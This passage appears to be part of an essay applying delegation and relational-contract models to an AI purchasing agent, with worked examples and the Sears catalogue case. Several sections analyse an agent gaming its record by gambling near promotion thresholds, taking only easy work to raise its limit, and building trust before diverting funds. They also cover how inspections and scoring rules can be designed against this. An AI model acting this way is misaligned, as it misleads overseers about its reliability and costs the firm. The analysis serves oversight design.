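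Luck can also lead firms that start out identical to end up organised differently. One may end with a fully empowered agent and earn 7 a month, while another ends with a restricted agent and earns 6. Li and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why similar firms organise themselves differently even when one of them keeps earning less as a result.

### Nothing left to promise

Once the promise reaches 10, the agent chooses its favourite every month, even when a bargain is available. The firm's average payoff drops from 8.8 to 7. The manager can't offer the agent anything better, and if she threatens anything worse, she breaks the promise that motivated the earlier good choices, so the agent's record no longer affects its authority.

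Permanent restriction also ends the use of the record, but a permanently restricted agent still has a reason to propose the bargain, since 7 is better than nothing. Only full authority leaves the firm with an agent that ignores its interests.

The manager therefore does well to delay rewarding the agent. Powell's advice in the Kellogg Insight article is to "backload their rewards as much as possible", and to do the same with punishments. In the example, she could reward a bargain by letting the agent take its favourite next month whatever turns up, but that would use up her promise early. She does better to let the promise grow and hand over authority only when it can grow no further.

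Permanent authority hurts the principal more when circumstances change. In an extension by Li and colleagues, a new project appears later, visible to everyone and worth more to the principal than any earlier one. Suppose it pays the principal 11 a month and the agent 5. A principal with no prior obligations would adopt it immediately. But an agent promised 10 must get 10 every month, and adopting the new project even once would leave it with less.

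The two sides can agree in advance to change what the agent is promised if the new project arrives. That doesn't help once the agent has full authority, because the only way to give the agent an average of 10 is to give it 10 whether or not the project arrives. The firm keeps earning 7 even when a project that would earn it 11 is available. Li and colleagues show that if such a project is unlikely enough to appear and the parties are impatient enough, there are histories after which the firm can never settle on it.

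### Taking authority back

One objection is that the manager should take authority back once the agent misuses it. Powell raises this himself when discussing the mail-order catalogue of the American retailer Sears, asking, "Why didn't Sears just take it away?" By the early 1990s the catalogue was losing a lot of money, and analysts had argued for years that the company should invest in its stores instead. According to Kellogg Insight, the catalogue division had once brought in a huge share of revenue and gained more power every year, until the company's leaders could not overrule it even when they knew they should.

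He answers that a manager who breaks such promises loses more than she gains. Without reliable incentives, an employee has no reason to consider the firm's welfare, or even to stay. In the model, authority that looks entrenched and abused can be a delayed reward for years of good choices. Li and colleagues conclude that power can become entrenched even when managers manage it optimally.

An agent with full authority has already stopped considering the firm's welfare, so the loss from an unreliable promise comes earlier. If the agent expects the manager to take authority back as soon as it disadvantages her, it won't give up its favourite option today in return for authority tomorrow. Cooperation then fails from the first month, and the firm can do no better than let the agent choose freely from the start. In the example, this lowers the relationship's value to the firm from 8.6 to 7.

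But this argument explains only why the manager wants to make the promise. When it falls due, the agent has already made the good choices, so she needs another reason not to break it. In the model, that reason is the threat that the agent will withdraw, which is the second half of Powell's answer. If she blocks its choice, both sides stop putting in effort and get nothing from then on. She keeps her promise because doing so gives her 7 rather than 0.

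The threat would also hurt the agent if carried out, so it is not always credible. After a breach, both sides would do better to forgive and start again than to end the relationship. A fresh start at the manager's preferred promise would be worth about 8.6 to her and 8.1 to the agent. If she expects the agent to accept that, she will break her promise, because 8.6 is better than 7. An agent that foresees this will not value the promise. The scheme therefore depends on the agent being willing to withdraw, or on other agents losing trust in the firm if they see it break its word. It also depends on the agent wanting authority, which is doubtful for an AI system.

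Firms can lose credibility without breaking any particular promise. *What Makes Agility Fragile?*, a later paper co-written by Li, considers a firm that relies on relational incentives and suffers shocks to its credibility. According to HKU Business School's summary, such a firm may switch to standardised work processes that ignore local information but perform tolerably well. Its workers lose discretion because they have less reason to believe the firm, even if their own conduct hasn't changed.

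The history of Sears only partly supports the model, because the catalogue eventually lost its authority. Wahba (2019) writes in *Sears Could've Been Amazon. Here's How It Blew Its Chances* that the catalogue brought in $4 billion a year at its peak in the 1980s, but rising mailing costs and low-margin products had made it unprofitable. It lost as much as $1 million a day, and Sears closed it in 1993. In the model, the agent's favourite project always earns the principal something, so keeping the promise is always better than a breakdown. If the favourite loses money, the principal is better off breaking the promise.

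Signs of the closure appeared as early as February 1991, when Sears included 1,400 of the catalogue division's jobs in a round of 9,000 layoffs and analysts were already speculating that it might scrap the division, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sears' Profit Falls 37% in 4th Quarter; 9,000 to Be Laid Off* (1991). By the time the catalogue closed, Sears also had a new head of retail, Arthur Martinez, who had come from the department store Saks Fifth Avenue in August 1992, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sears' Retail Chief to Get $1.53 Million* (1993) reports. An outsider who made none of the old promises may find them easier to drop. If that happened at Sears, the promises depended on particular managers rather than on the firm, and an agent that relies on such a promise has to consider how long its manager will stay.

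The catalogue division may also never have held its power as a reward. Sears sold only by catalogue until it opened its first store in 1925, so the division was originally the whole company. According to Raff and Temin's *Sears, Roebuck in the Twentieth Century* (1999), when the executive Robert Wood wanted to build urban stores in the 1920s, his opponents objected that the stores would take business from mail order, which was still the largest part of the company. The division was therefore influential long before the decades in which it could have earned authority by good conduct.

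Raff and Temin explain Sears's near disaster in the 1980s without appealing to a promise. In their account, the managers understood that new ventures had to build on the company's existing strengths, but could not let go of ways of doing business that had worked after the Second World War. Managers will go on funding an old business if they mistakenly believe in it or if they are keeping an expensive promise to it, so the losses alone fit either explanation. Evidence that Sears's leaders wanted to cut the catalogue earlier, but held back because of what they had promised, would favour Powell's explanation.

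## Why discretion can shrink as a relationship matures

A firm has little reason to keep a promise of lasting authority if doing so loses it money every month, as the Sears catalogue eventually did. *Repeated delegation* (Lipnowski and Ramos, 2020) studies a principal in this position, who rewards good decisions with future authority. Her agent ends up with less authority than it had at the start.

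### A budget that runs down

*Repeated delegation* models a relationship in which, each period, the principal either freezes spending, which gives both sides nothing, or lets the agent decide whether to adopt a project. Only the agent can tell whether the project is good or bad. The principal wants only good projects adopted, while the agent wants to adopt them all. The principal cannot commit in advance to later decisions.

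Suppose the purchasing agent finds one possible order a month, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Every order costs the firm 8. A good order is worth 10 and a bad one 5, so the firm gains 2 or loses 3. The agent cares about the value of what it buys, not its cost. The manager sees whether the agent placed an order but never learns what the order was worth. The discount factor is 0.9, and the monthly payoffs below are discounted averages.

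An agent that bought everything would cost the firm 0.5 a month, so unless something restrains it, the manager will freeze spending permanently. One restraint is a temporary freeze after every order, lasting two months (with a probability of 60 per cent) or three (40 per cent). The agent then gives up later benefits with a present value of 5 each time it places an order. That is exactly what it gains from a bad order, so it is willing to pass up bad orders but still places good ones. The firm earns 0.5 a month and the agent gets 2.5. But the agent can't buy anything during a freeze, so the firm misses about half of the good orders.

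The manager can do better by tolerating a bad order later as a reward for restraint now. Lipnowski and Ramos show that the best equilibria use a "Dynamic Capital Budget" with two regimes. In an example with a very small budget, the agent starts with 0.66 units of credit, and each order uses one unit. In any month without an order, the credit grows by a factor of 1/0.9, up to one unit. An agent who orders with less than one unit makes up the difference by accepting some chance of a one-month freeze.

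| Months without an order | Credit | Chance of a freeze after an order | What the agent buys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.66 | 76% | Good orders only |
| 1 | 0.73 | 60% | Good orders only |
| 2 | 0.81 | 42% | Good orders only |
| 3 | 0.90 | 22% | Good orders only |
| 4 | 1.00 | None | Anything |

The agent passes up bad orders as long as doing so increases its credit. After four months without an order, the credit covers a whole order and waiting longer wouldn't increase it, so in the fifth month the agent buys whatever turns up, and the manager lets it.

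The agent's first order, whenever it comes, uses up the credit. A balance of zero earns no interest, so later restraint cannot rebuild it, and every order after the first leads to a freeze of two or three months.

With this small budget, the firm earns about 0.56 a month instead of 0.50, and the agent gets 2.83 instead of 2.50. The firm gains because the early freeze is short or doesn't happen, so it misses fewer good orders. The downside is one month of indiscriminate buying, which happens only if the first four orders on offer are all bad, a 1 in 16 chance.

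A larger budget would last longer, but a long enough run of good orders uses up any budget. Lipnowski and Ramos call the agent's loss of autonomy "inevitable". They add that a maturing organisation generates "lower revenue at a higher yield". In the example, the agent can lose its freedom without placing a bad order. Once the credit has gone, every order it places is good, but its purchases are worth 2.5 a month on average, compared with 7.5 in a month when it can buy anything.

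### When a permanent handover is credible

In Li, Matouschek and Powell's model, the agent can earn full authority permanently. The principal can't make binding promises in either that model or this one, so the difference comes from how much the principal gets when the agent does as it likes. In the example used for their model, full authority still earned the firm 7 a month, and breaking the promise would have left it with nothing. Here, full authority would cost the firm 0.5 a month, and the manager can always get zero by freezing spending, so a promise of permanent full authority isn't credible.

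The same reasoning limits smaller promises. If the agent took every good order and two thirds of the bad ones, the firm would just break even and the agent would get about 6.7 a month. The manager would break any promise worth more than that to the agent.

The manager can prefer a permanent handover to a permanent freeze even when a bad order is worse than no order. If bad orders were worth 7 instead of 5, each would still lose the firm 1, but an agent that bought everything would earn it 0.5 a month on average. A firm deciding whether it can credibly promise full authority therefore has to estimate the average result of unsupervised decisions, including the good ones.

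*Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) starts from the observation that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so she can delegate only informally, through a relational contract. In the paper's model, she is more tempted to overturn a decision if she knows what the project is worth when she decides whether to let it through. In the example, a manager who grants a free month without seeing the order expects to lose 0.5, but one who can see that the order is bad knows she will lose 3.

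*Baker Gibbons Murphy (1999)* (2010), a set of reading notes on their model, gives the condition under which the boss keeps her word:

Y_L + Y_D/r > Y_C/r.

Y_L is her negative payoff from the project she would like to block. Y_D is her average payoff per period if delegation continues, Y_C is her payoff per period if she breaks her promise and makes the decisions herself from then on, and r is the interest rate per period. A discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to an r of about 0.11, so the manager lets a bad order through only if delegation is worth at least 0.33 a month more than the alternative. If the alternative is a freeze, continued delegation at 0.5 a month is enough. But if she learns to do the buying herself and could earn 0.3 a month that way, delegation is worth only 0.2 a month more and she blocks the order, so a firm can become less able to keep its promises because it has found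 another way to do the agent's work.

### What commitment would change

*Dynamic Mechanisms without Money* (Guo and Hörner, 2015) considers a principal who can commit and who decides in each round whether to supply a unit that the agent always wants but that is sometimes worth less than it costs. In the simplest case, where values are independent from round to round, the payoffs have the same form as in the purchasing example. The agent again holds a kind of credit, a number of units it can claim with "no questions asked". At first the agent receives a unit exactly when it is worth more than it costs. Eventually the principal either supplies every unit from then on or never supplies another.

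In the example, unspent credit grows by a factor of 1/0.9 each month, so an agent could reach permanent supply by building up a credit of ten orders. It could then place one order a month forever, since spending one leaves nine, and nine grows back to ten. A manager who could commit would let the credit grow that far and then accept a permanent loss of 0.5 a month. She would agree to this in advance because the prospect of permanent supply keeps the agent selective for a long time. A manager who couldn't commit would freeze spending before the credit reached ten, so the agent would have less reason to be selective from the start.

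Commitment therefore allows the agent to end with full authority but doesn't guarantee it. In Guo and Hörner's model, an unlucky agent permanently loses supply, and efficiency falls over time whatever the outcome. In Martellini and Menzio's model of biased hiring, the principal rewards and punishes the agent by changing the probability that the agent takes over the hiring decision. Once the agent takes over, she keeps the decision permanently and hires every applicant.

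### A spending account with audits

In these models, the manager can influence the agent only by changing how much freedom it will have later. In practice, she can also check an order before paying for it. *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting* (Malenko, 2018) combines the two methods. The agent in its model is a division manager who sees investment projects arrive and knows how good they are, but gets a private benefit from every dollar spent. Headquarters can commit to a long-term plan, and it can audit any project at a fixed cost to learn the project's true quality.

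The best plan gives the division manager a spending account that headquarters tops up over time. The manager pays for small projects from the account without asking. Headquarters audits projects above a threshold. If the manager's claim about the project is true, headquarters pays the whole cost and leaves the account unchanged. If the claim is false, headquarters stops all further spending by the manager.

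Suppose the purchasing agent has $20,000 in its account and the threshold is $5,000. The agent discounts the future at 10 per cent a month, so money left there has to grow by 10 per cent a month to make waiting as attractive as spending now. The firm subtracts $600 from each month's top-up because it expects to pay for one $12,000 order about every 20 months. The agent benefits from those orders too, so they provide part of what the firm has promised it.

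| Month | Opening balance | Small orders | Large order paid by the firm | Top-up | Closing balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $20,000 | $3,000 | – | $1,100 | $18,100 |
| 2 | $18,100 | $1,000 | $12,000 | $1,110 | $18,210 |
| 3 | $18,210 | – | – | $1,221 | $19,431 |

In the second month, the agent could have avoided the audit by splitting the $12,000 order into three of $4,000. It had no reason to do this, because the $12,000 would have come out of its own account. It also would not gain by presenting a small need as a large one, because the audit would expose the claim.

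The firm audits the $12,000 order even though the account could cover it. Malenko explains that if the firm skips an audit, it has to discourage exaggeration by reducing the agent's future spending, and a larger order requires a larger reduction. The loss from restricting later purchases therefore rises with the size of the order, while an audit costs the same for any order, so the firm audits the large ones. Because it checks each large order on its own merits, it never has to raise the agent's limit to $12,000 based on a record of buying printer paper.

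In the basic model, headquarters never learns what a project was worth, so the account depends on how much the agent has spent, not how well. When Malenko lets headquarters observe results, the top-ups also depend on performance. A good record then increases the agent's discretion, but heavy spending still reduces it.

An account that carries over also avoids the rush to spend at the end of a budget year. In *Ending Wasteful Year-End Spending*, Siemroth (2023) finds in a two-period model that an organisation should let the agent keep some, though not necessarily all, of its unused funds, and should usually audit only large amounts.

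Malenko's plan relies on commitment, but some version of the audit threshold can work without it. The economist Marina Halac studies an arrangement in which the agent may either choose any action up to a threshold or request an audit, which leads to the efficient action. When audits are expensive, a principal with full commitment may prefer to audit only mid-range actions. If the principal can't commit to inefficient decisions after seeing the audit's result, it is always best to let the agent choose freely up to a threshold and require an audit above it.

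### How oversight responds to trust

A principal who can't commit to the agent's future authority usually can't commit to future inspections either. Once she is confident that the agent is behaving well, she would rather save the expense of inspecting, and an agent that expects her to stop has less reason to behave well. Achim and Knoepfle (2024), in *Relational Enforcement*, find that a principal without commitment inspects at regular intervals, although she would benefit from being able to commit to random inspections.

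*The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2025) models a relationship in which trust rises and falls. The principal repeatedly decides whether to approve resources for an agent that must put in private effort to remain eligible, and only costly inspections reveal whether it is still eligible. When trust is high, effort and oversight are substitutes over time. If the principal expects the agent to work hard, she has less reason to inspect, which weakens the agent's reason to work. The principal and agent settle on random inspections and moderate effort. When trust is low, effort and oversight are complements, so each makes the other more worthwhile.

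Cheaper inspections can backfire if they lead a firm to inspect more often. *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending* (Ablyatifov and Lukyanov, 2026) points out that in Achim and Knoepfle's model, more frequent inspections shorten the periods of trust and can remove the agent's reason to make an effort. A purchasing agent that checks prices carefully to earn six months without a review has less to gain from doing so if the firm buys software that reviews it every week.

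Ablyatifov and Lukyanov's own model adds uncertainty about the agent's reliability. A grant administrator deals with an agency that either always carries out its projects or diverts the money when it gains by doing so, and she doesn't know which. In each period she can refuse funding, fund with an audit programme or fund without one, and she can't commit to future decisions. Suppose that a completed project is worth 10 to her and costs her 6 to fund. The audit programme costs 1 and inspects half of the projects, and the discount factor is 0.9. She then refuses funding if she thinks the agency is less than 27 per cent likely to be reliable, funds with an audit between 27 and 90 per cent, and funds without one above 90 per cent.

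A clean first inspection raises her confidence in an agency to 90 per cent, and she then leaves about 22 per cent of its projects outside the audit programme. So discretion grows with a good record here, even though she can't commit and an unreliable agency would cost her money. At 90 per cent confidence, an unaudited project still earns her 3 on average. The learning motive can support an increase in discretion that would not be credible as a permanent reward, because the record has changed what she expects from an unsupervised agent.

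Halving the cost of the audit programme raises the trust required for unaudited funding from 90 to 95 per cent. For an agency that starts with even odds of being reliable, the administrator's expected payoff rises from about 1.1 to 1.3 a period. But an unreliable agency's chance of passing its first inspection falls from 11 to 5 per cent. The long-run share of projects that agencies complete falls from about 54 to 52 per cent, because some agencies that lose funding would have carried out the audited part of their work.

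### Needs that change slowly

The agent's influence can also shrink because of the kind of information it has. In Chen (2022), *Dynamic delegation with a persistent state*, the agent privately observes a need that drifts over time, so high need today predicts high need later. The agent wants the largest possible allocation whatever the need. The principal can commit, but can get honest reports only by promising a fixed total, with later amounts discounted, so a higher allocation now means a lower one later.

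With only two periods, the second allocation can't respond to the second report, since the agent would always claim the higher need. Chen works through a case in which need grows exponentially with the underlying state and the principal has a total of about $4,370 for two months. If the first month's need is $1,000, she allocates $1,860 now and $2,510 next month. If the first month's need is $2,720, she allocates only $1,300 now and $3,070 next month. She cuts the first month's budget when the agent truthfully reports a higher need because she expects next month's need to be higher still and can't increase both amounts. Chen warns against reading such a cut as distrust or punishment.

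With a fixed end date, the principal's decisions depend less and less on the agent's reports, and by the end not at all. In the version without an end date, the reports can keep affecting her decisions, but her expected costs still rise over time as the promised total drifts away from what the firm needs. Neither change is evidence about the agent's honesty, because she would face the same problem with any agent that always wanted more.

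Commitment doesn't decide the direction alone. In the comparison below, discretion can rise or fall both with it and without it.

| Model | What the principal cannot see | Can she commit? | Path of discretion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guo | The agent's initial estimate of the project | Not needed in the main case | A deadline, which success extends or removes |
| Li and colleagues | Which projects are available | No | Up and down, then permanent full authority or restriction |
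| Lipnowski and Ramos | Whether each project is good | No | More freedom early, less later |
| Guo and Hörner | The value of each unit | Yes | Ends with every unit or none |
| Malenko | The arrival and quality of projects | Yes | Falls with spending, recovers with top-ups |
| Achim and Knoepfle | The agent's effort and current eligibility | No | Approval and inspection vary with trust |
| Ablyatifov and Lukyanov | Whether the agency is reliable | Only for the current period | Less auditing after a clean inspection, no funding after a diversion |
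| Chen | A need that changes slowly | Yes | Influence fades as a deadline approaches |

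## Taking bad risks to build a record

The rule that set the purchasing agent's limit from its failure rate assumed that the agent doesn't choose risks to make its record look good. But even a competent agent that wishes the firm well can have a reason to do this when its authority depends on visible success.

### One order short of promotion

Suppose the firm will promote the agent to a higher limit if the agent has saved at least $3,000 by the end of the quarter, and one order remains. A known supplier would save $200 for certain. An untested supplier has a 30 per cent chance of saving $600, but would otherwise fail to deliver and cost the firm $1,000, so choosing it loses $520 on average. The agent counts the firm's gains and losses as its own, and also values the promotion at $3,000.

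| Saved so far | Worth of the safe order to the agent | Worth of the gamble to the agent | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $200 | –$520 | Safe order |
| $2,400 | $200 | $380 | Gamble |
| $2,900 | $3,200 | $380 | Safe order |

With $1,000 saved, neither order reaches the target, and with $2,900 saved, the safe order is enough. With $2,400 saved, only the gamble can bring promotion. A 30 per cent chance of promotion is worth $900 to the agent, more than the $720 the firm loses on average when the agent gambles instead of placing the safe order. If the gamble pays off, the manager sees a $600 saving and promotes the agent for a bad decision.

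### When the firm stops delegating altogether

A firm that expects such gambles may decide that delegation isn't worth it. *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting* (Deb, Mitchell and Pai, 2022) shows how severe this problem can be. In each period of the model, a principal decides whether to pay for another round with an agent that may or may not be competent. The agent knows whether it is competent, doesn't care how its projects turn out, and wants only to be kept on for as long as possible.

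In purchasing terms, say the firm pays $10 for each month it uses the agent. A success is worth $100 to the firm and a failure costs it $350. An incompetent agent only ever finds bad orders. A competent one finds one of three kinds each month:

| Order | How often a competent agent finds it | Chance of success | Average worth to the firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 30% | 100% | $100 |
| Risky | 40% | 25% | –$237.50 |
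| Bad | 30% | 0% | –$350 |

The agent can place the order or do nothing, and neither costs it anything. The firm sees whether the agent placed an order and whether it succeeded, but not what kind of order it was. Only a competent agent can succeed, so one success proves that the agent is competent.

If the firm knew that the agent was competent, it would keep the agent whatever happened. The agent would then have nothing to gain from risky orders and would be willing to place only good ones. The firm would earn an average of $20 a month, worth $200 in total at δ = 0.9.

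Now suppose the firm puts probability p on the agent being competent, and gives it one month to prove itself. A success earns it a permanent place and anything else ends the arrangement. A competent agent will then place risky orders as well as good ones, since doing nothing guarantees dismissal. It succeeds 40 per cent of the time and fails 30 per cent of the time. A success is worth $100 now plus 0.9 × $200 in later months, so the trial is worth at most

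p × 0.4 × $280 − p × 0.3 × $350 − $10 = $7p − $10.

This value is negative for every p, even though it leaves out any losses from an incompetent agent's orders. Deb and colleagues say that quality control is necessary when the value is zero or less, meaning that the firm can profit from delegation only if a competent agent turns down some of its risky orders. At p = 0.99, turning down one risky order in ten would be enough to make the trial worth something, and placing only good orders would make it worth about $73.

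Deb and colleagues prove that the firm can't obtain even this much restraint, however it varies its response to the agent's record. If the firm starts delegating, each month costs it $10, so even a patient firm will stop if its confidence in the agent falls far enough. Its confidence could level off before that point, slipping a little less each month, only if successes became very rare, and then they would no longer cover the $10. So some month must be the agent's last chance, after which the firm will drop it unless it succeeds.

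In that month, a competent agent with a risky order has a 25 per cent chance of staying if it places the order and no chance if it doesn't, so it places the order. An incompetent agent must sometimes place bad orders too. If it never did, the firm would treat any order, even one that failed, as proof of competence and keep the agent. An incompetent agent would then place an order so that the firm would keep it too.

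The last-chance month is therefore no better for the firm than the one-month trial, so the firm expects to lose money on it and won't delegate. Since every arrangement has to contain such a month, the firm never delegates. With other numbers, the trial might be worthwhile at high confidence and lose money only at the firm's starting level of confidence. The proof then also needs to show that confidence can't rise along every path that lacks a success.

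When the firm is certain that the agent is competent, delegation is worth $200 to it, but when the firm is only 99 per cent sure, delegation is worth nothing.

The collapse depends on how much the firm values the future. At δ = 0.95, a competent agent is worth $400 in the long run, and the one-month trial is worth about $76 even though the agent takes every risky order, so the firm delegates and puts up with the gambling. The collapse also depends on the firm being unable to inspect orders before paying for them. If it could afford to audit them, as headquarters does in Malenko's model, it could refuse the risky ones.

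Bonuses don't solve the problem. Paying the agent for success makes gambling more attractive. Paying it to place no order might encourage restraint when it is on its last chance, but by then the firm is about to end the relationship and has no reason to pay. If the agent could reimburse the firm for failures, the problem would disappear. Deb and colleagues suggest giving human experts stock options so that failures cost them something, although a long vesting period would give them another reason to gamble to keep their jobs.

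### Agreeing to part after success

In their proof, Deb and colleagues consider only equilibria in which there is some chance that the firm uses the agent again after first becoming certain that the agent is competent. This restriction seems mild, because the relationship is worth most at that point. Without it, an incompetent agent in the last-chance month would have no reason to copy a competent one, and a success would not necessarily earn the agent more time.

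Suppose instead that both sides expect the arrangement to end after 15 months whatever happens. The firm has no reason to continue after that date because it expects the agent to do nothing. The agent has no reason to act because it expects the firm to leave. Since success and failure don't affect how long the agent stays, it is willing to place only good orders, as it was when the firm knew its type.

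In the example, this arrangement is worth about $156 to the firm and can last at most 15 months. After 14 months without a success, the firm is still 40 per cent confident, which is enough to justify another $10, but one more month without a success would take its confidence too low. The drawback is that a competent agent has almost certainly succeeded by month 15, and the firm lets it go just when keeping it would be worth $200. Both sides would rather carry on, and if the agent expects them to, it again has a reason to gamble. A rule that neither side can waive is therefore safer than an informal understanding. Deb and colleagues apply this to term limits for politicians. In the model, term limits work because they force out people who have proved they are good at the job, which is what opponents object to.

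Another arrangement lets some successful agents stay permanently. In the first month, a success earns a permanent place and a failure means dismissal, but an agent that does nothing gets a second month. A competent agent with a risky order therefore waits. In the second month it takes risky orders, because this is its last chance to win a permanent place. If it doesn't succeed, it gets a third and final month, in which even a success won't save it, so it is willing to place only good orders. The firm expects to lose about $3 in the second month and more than recovers this in the third. In the example, the whole arrangement is worth about $78, half the value of the fixed term. The fixed term loses its advantage as the firm becomes more patient, because it ends after month 15 and the firm gives up any later gains.

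A firm can also commit to the agent for several months at a time. Deb and colleagues compare this to a magazine subscription, which frees the publisher from earning every click. They cite the technology magazine *Wired*, whose editor wrote in 2019 that its paywall meant nobody on staff would have to produce clickbait. The equivalent for a purchasing agent is less frequent reviews, but the firm then pays an incompetent agent for longer.

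### The honest mechanic

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) presents an earlier model in which a good agent is so keen to avoid looking bad that the relationship loses all its value. In the model, as set out in *Lecture 10* (Wolitzky, 2024), a mechanic serves a series of motorists, each of whom visits once. Every car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later customers can see which repairs the mechanic did, but not which ones the cars needed.

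A long run of engine replacements makes the mechanic look bad, even if every car needed one. Suppose customers would stop coming after the hundredth replacement in a row. A good mechanic who has replaced 99 engines, and whose next customer also needs a replacement, can do a tune-up instead to prove that he isn't the bad type. Suppose also that the right repair is worth $100 each to the customer and a good mechanic, and that the wrong one costs each of them $150. A good mechanic with a discount factor above about 0.71 is then better off doing the wrong repair once to keep his business.

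The customer can work this out too. She knows that, whatever her car needs, a good mechanic will do a tune-up and a bad one will replace the engine, so she stays away. The mechanic therefore loses his business after 99 engines, which gives him a reason to do an unnecessary tune-up after 98. The same reasoning applies at every earlier point, so nobody ever hires him, even if bad mechanics are very rare. As in Deb and colleagues' model, this result assumes that customers return to a mechanic who has proved himself. Without that assumption he gets some work, but a good mechanic's average payoff still falls towards zero as he becomes more patient.

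Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, identify the general conditions for this kind of collapse. Customers must be free to stay away, and any behavior that would make them want to hire the agent must be behavior that might sometimes look like a bad agent's. Mechanics who do the right repair out of habit, without thinking about their reputation, prevent the collapse only if they are common enough relative to bad ones.

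The two models apply to different parts of purchasing. If the manager sees how every order turns out, the mechanic's problem is less likely to arise. Deb and colleagues point out that it would disappear if customers could observe the results of past repairs, although Ely and colleagues find that it persists if that information is at all inaccurate. The temptation to gamble remains even when the manager sees every success and failure. The mechanic's problem also requires a succession of short-term customers, and Ely and Välimäki show that the losses can be avoided when everyone takes a long view. A firm that uses the same purchasing agent for years is closer to Deb and colleagues' principal, who looks ahead but not indefinitely.

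### Taking only easy work

An agent that needs a clean record, rather than a visible success, has an incentive to avoid risk. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, warns that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

Suppose half the firm's orders are routine and half involve unfamiliar products. The agent fails on 1 per cent of the routine orders and 10 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, while the firm's staff fail on 20 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. If the agent takes every order, its failure rate is 5.5 per cent, and a tolerated loss of $5 per order gives it a limit of about $91. If it declines every unfamiliar order, its failure rate falls to 1 per cent and its limit rises to $500. The firm then gives the agent more authority for leaving the unfamiliar orders to staff, who fail on them twice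 as often.

The temptation is strongest just before a promotion. Under Taneja and Weber's rule of 149 clean approvals in a row, an agent that has reached 140 needs only nine more. A rejection would send it back to zero, and with a failure rate of 1 per cent it would then need 347 attempts on average. It therefore has good reason to avoid anything unfamiliar until it has been promoted. An agent might also collect easy successes so that it can cheat later, when its limit is high, but easy successes make the record misleading even if the agent has no such plan.

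### Scoring rules and their costs

The gamble in the first example benefits the agent because its authority jumps at $3,000. The firm could instead adjust the limit gradually, so that each dollar saved earns the agent authority it values at a dollar, and each dollar lost takes away as much. The gamble would then cost the agent $1,040 on average, counting the firm's losses as well as its own, while the safe order would gain it $400. But this works only while the agent has authority to lose. An agent whose limit is already near zero, like the competent agent on its last chance, risks little by gambling.

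To discourage the agent from choosing easy work, the firm can compare it with the staff on each class of order. Let f be the staff's failure rate for the class. The agent gains f points for a success and loses 1 − f for a failure, so an agent that only matches the staff scores zero on average. In the example, the agent gains an average of 0.10 points on each unfamiliar order. If the staff fail on 1 per cent of routine orders, as the agent does, it gains nothing on average from those orders, so it has a reason to take the harder work.

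This requires a reliable staff record for every class, and the agent may notice differences within a class that the firm can't see. If it would fail on 2 per cent of the easier half of the unfamiliar orders and 18 per cent of the harder half, it can raise its average score from 0.10 to 0.18 by declining the harder half. Adding up the scores instead of averaging them would remove this incentive, because each harder order still adds 0.02 on average, but it would also favour agents that simply handle more orders. Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing the single reputation score with credentials for particular skills, issued by other agents, though the firm would then have to decide which issuers to believe.

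Grading the decision instead of its outcome addresses gambling more directly. A reviewer who knew the odds in the first example would mark choosing the untested supplier as a mistake even if the supplier delivered. Tomašev and colleagues propose scoring how an agent carries out a task, including whether its reasoning is sound and whether it follows safety rules. They note that tracking the process takes more resources than checking the result, and that a model's written reasoning does not always match its internal process.

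Watching decisions can also make them worse. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) gives an example that can be applied to a choice between keeping a supplier and switching to a new one. Each option is right half the time. An able agent's evidence always favors switching when switching is right, but is no better than a coin toss when keeping the supplier is right. A weak agent's evidence is always a coin toss. Evidence for switching is therefore a sign of ability. The agent doesn't know how able it is, but wants the manager to think well of it.

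If the manager sees both the agent's choice and how it turned out, the agent will always switch suppliers. Suppose she starts with even odds that the agent is able and expects it to follow its evidence. When switching was right, her estimate that the agent is able rises to two thirds if it switched and falls to zero if it didn't. When keeping the supplier was right, her estimate stays at one half whatever the agent chose. Switching therefore never makes the agent look worse than keeping the supplier would, but an agent that always switches is right only half the time. If the manager sees only whether the choice turned out well, the agent does best to follow its evidence. It is then right five times in eight, and she learns something about its ability.

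In Prat's model the manager sees the decision but not the evidence behind it. A firm that grades decisions should therefore keep the quotes, delivery records and other information the agent had at the time, and judge each decision against them. Grading the agent on how closely it resembles a typical good buyer will lead it to conform.

Scoring by outcomes has its own weakness when some mistakes do much more harm than others. Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that an expert whose results are visible may become more likely to choose the option most likely to be right, and that this can hurt the principal. For example, a supplier that saves the firm $100 on nine orders in ten but loses it $2,000 on the tenth costs the firm an average of $110 per order. An agent scored on how often it is right will still choose that supplier, so the firm needs to score the amounts gained and lost.

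The firm could also give credit for refusing an order when no good one is available. If it credited every refusal, an incompetent agent could earn a perfect record by never buying anything. Backus and Little (2018), in *I Don't Know*, study a similar problem with experts who dislike admitting ignorance. Even a good expert can't answer some questions. Checking whether experts were right is not enough to make them admit this, because a good expert facing such a question knows as little about the answer as a bad one, and either might guess correctly. But only the good expert knows that the question is unanswerable. If the decision-maker later checks whether it could have been answered, good experts can say that they don't know without hurting their reputations.

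For the purchasing agent, this means checking whether a sound order was available when it refused. This check discourages both distortions, since the agent gains by turning down a gamble and loses by turning down a difficult order it could have handled. The checker must understand purchasing well enough to find the order the agent missed, and Backus and Little suggest that other experts may be the best people to manage experts. Checking only a sample saves money but requires heavier penalties. If the firm checks one refusal in ten and credits the rest automatically, the agent will lose points on average for unjustified refusals only if the penalty is more than nine times the credit.

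## Misusing trust once the limit is high, and starting again under a new name

An agent that intends to steal has good reason to keep a clean record first. Suppose an outside operator runs the purchasing agent, and the agent's only aim is to make money for the operator. Each month the firm lets the agent spend up to a limit L. The agent can do the work and earn a fee equal to a share r of the limit, or divert the whole limit to its operator. The firm notices a theft at once and never uses the agent again.

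### When honesty pays

If the limit never changes, staying honest forever is worth

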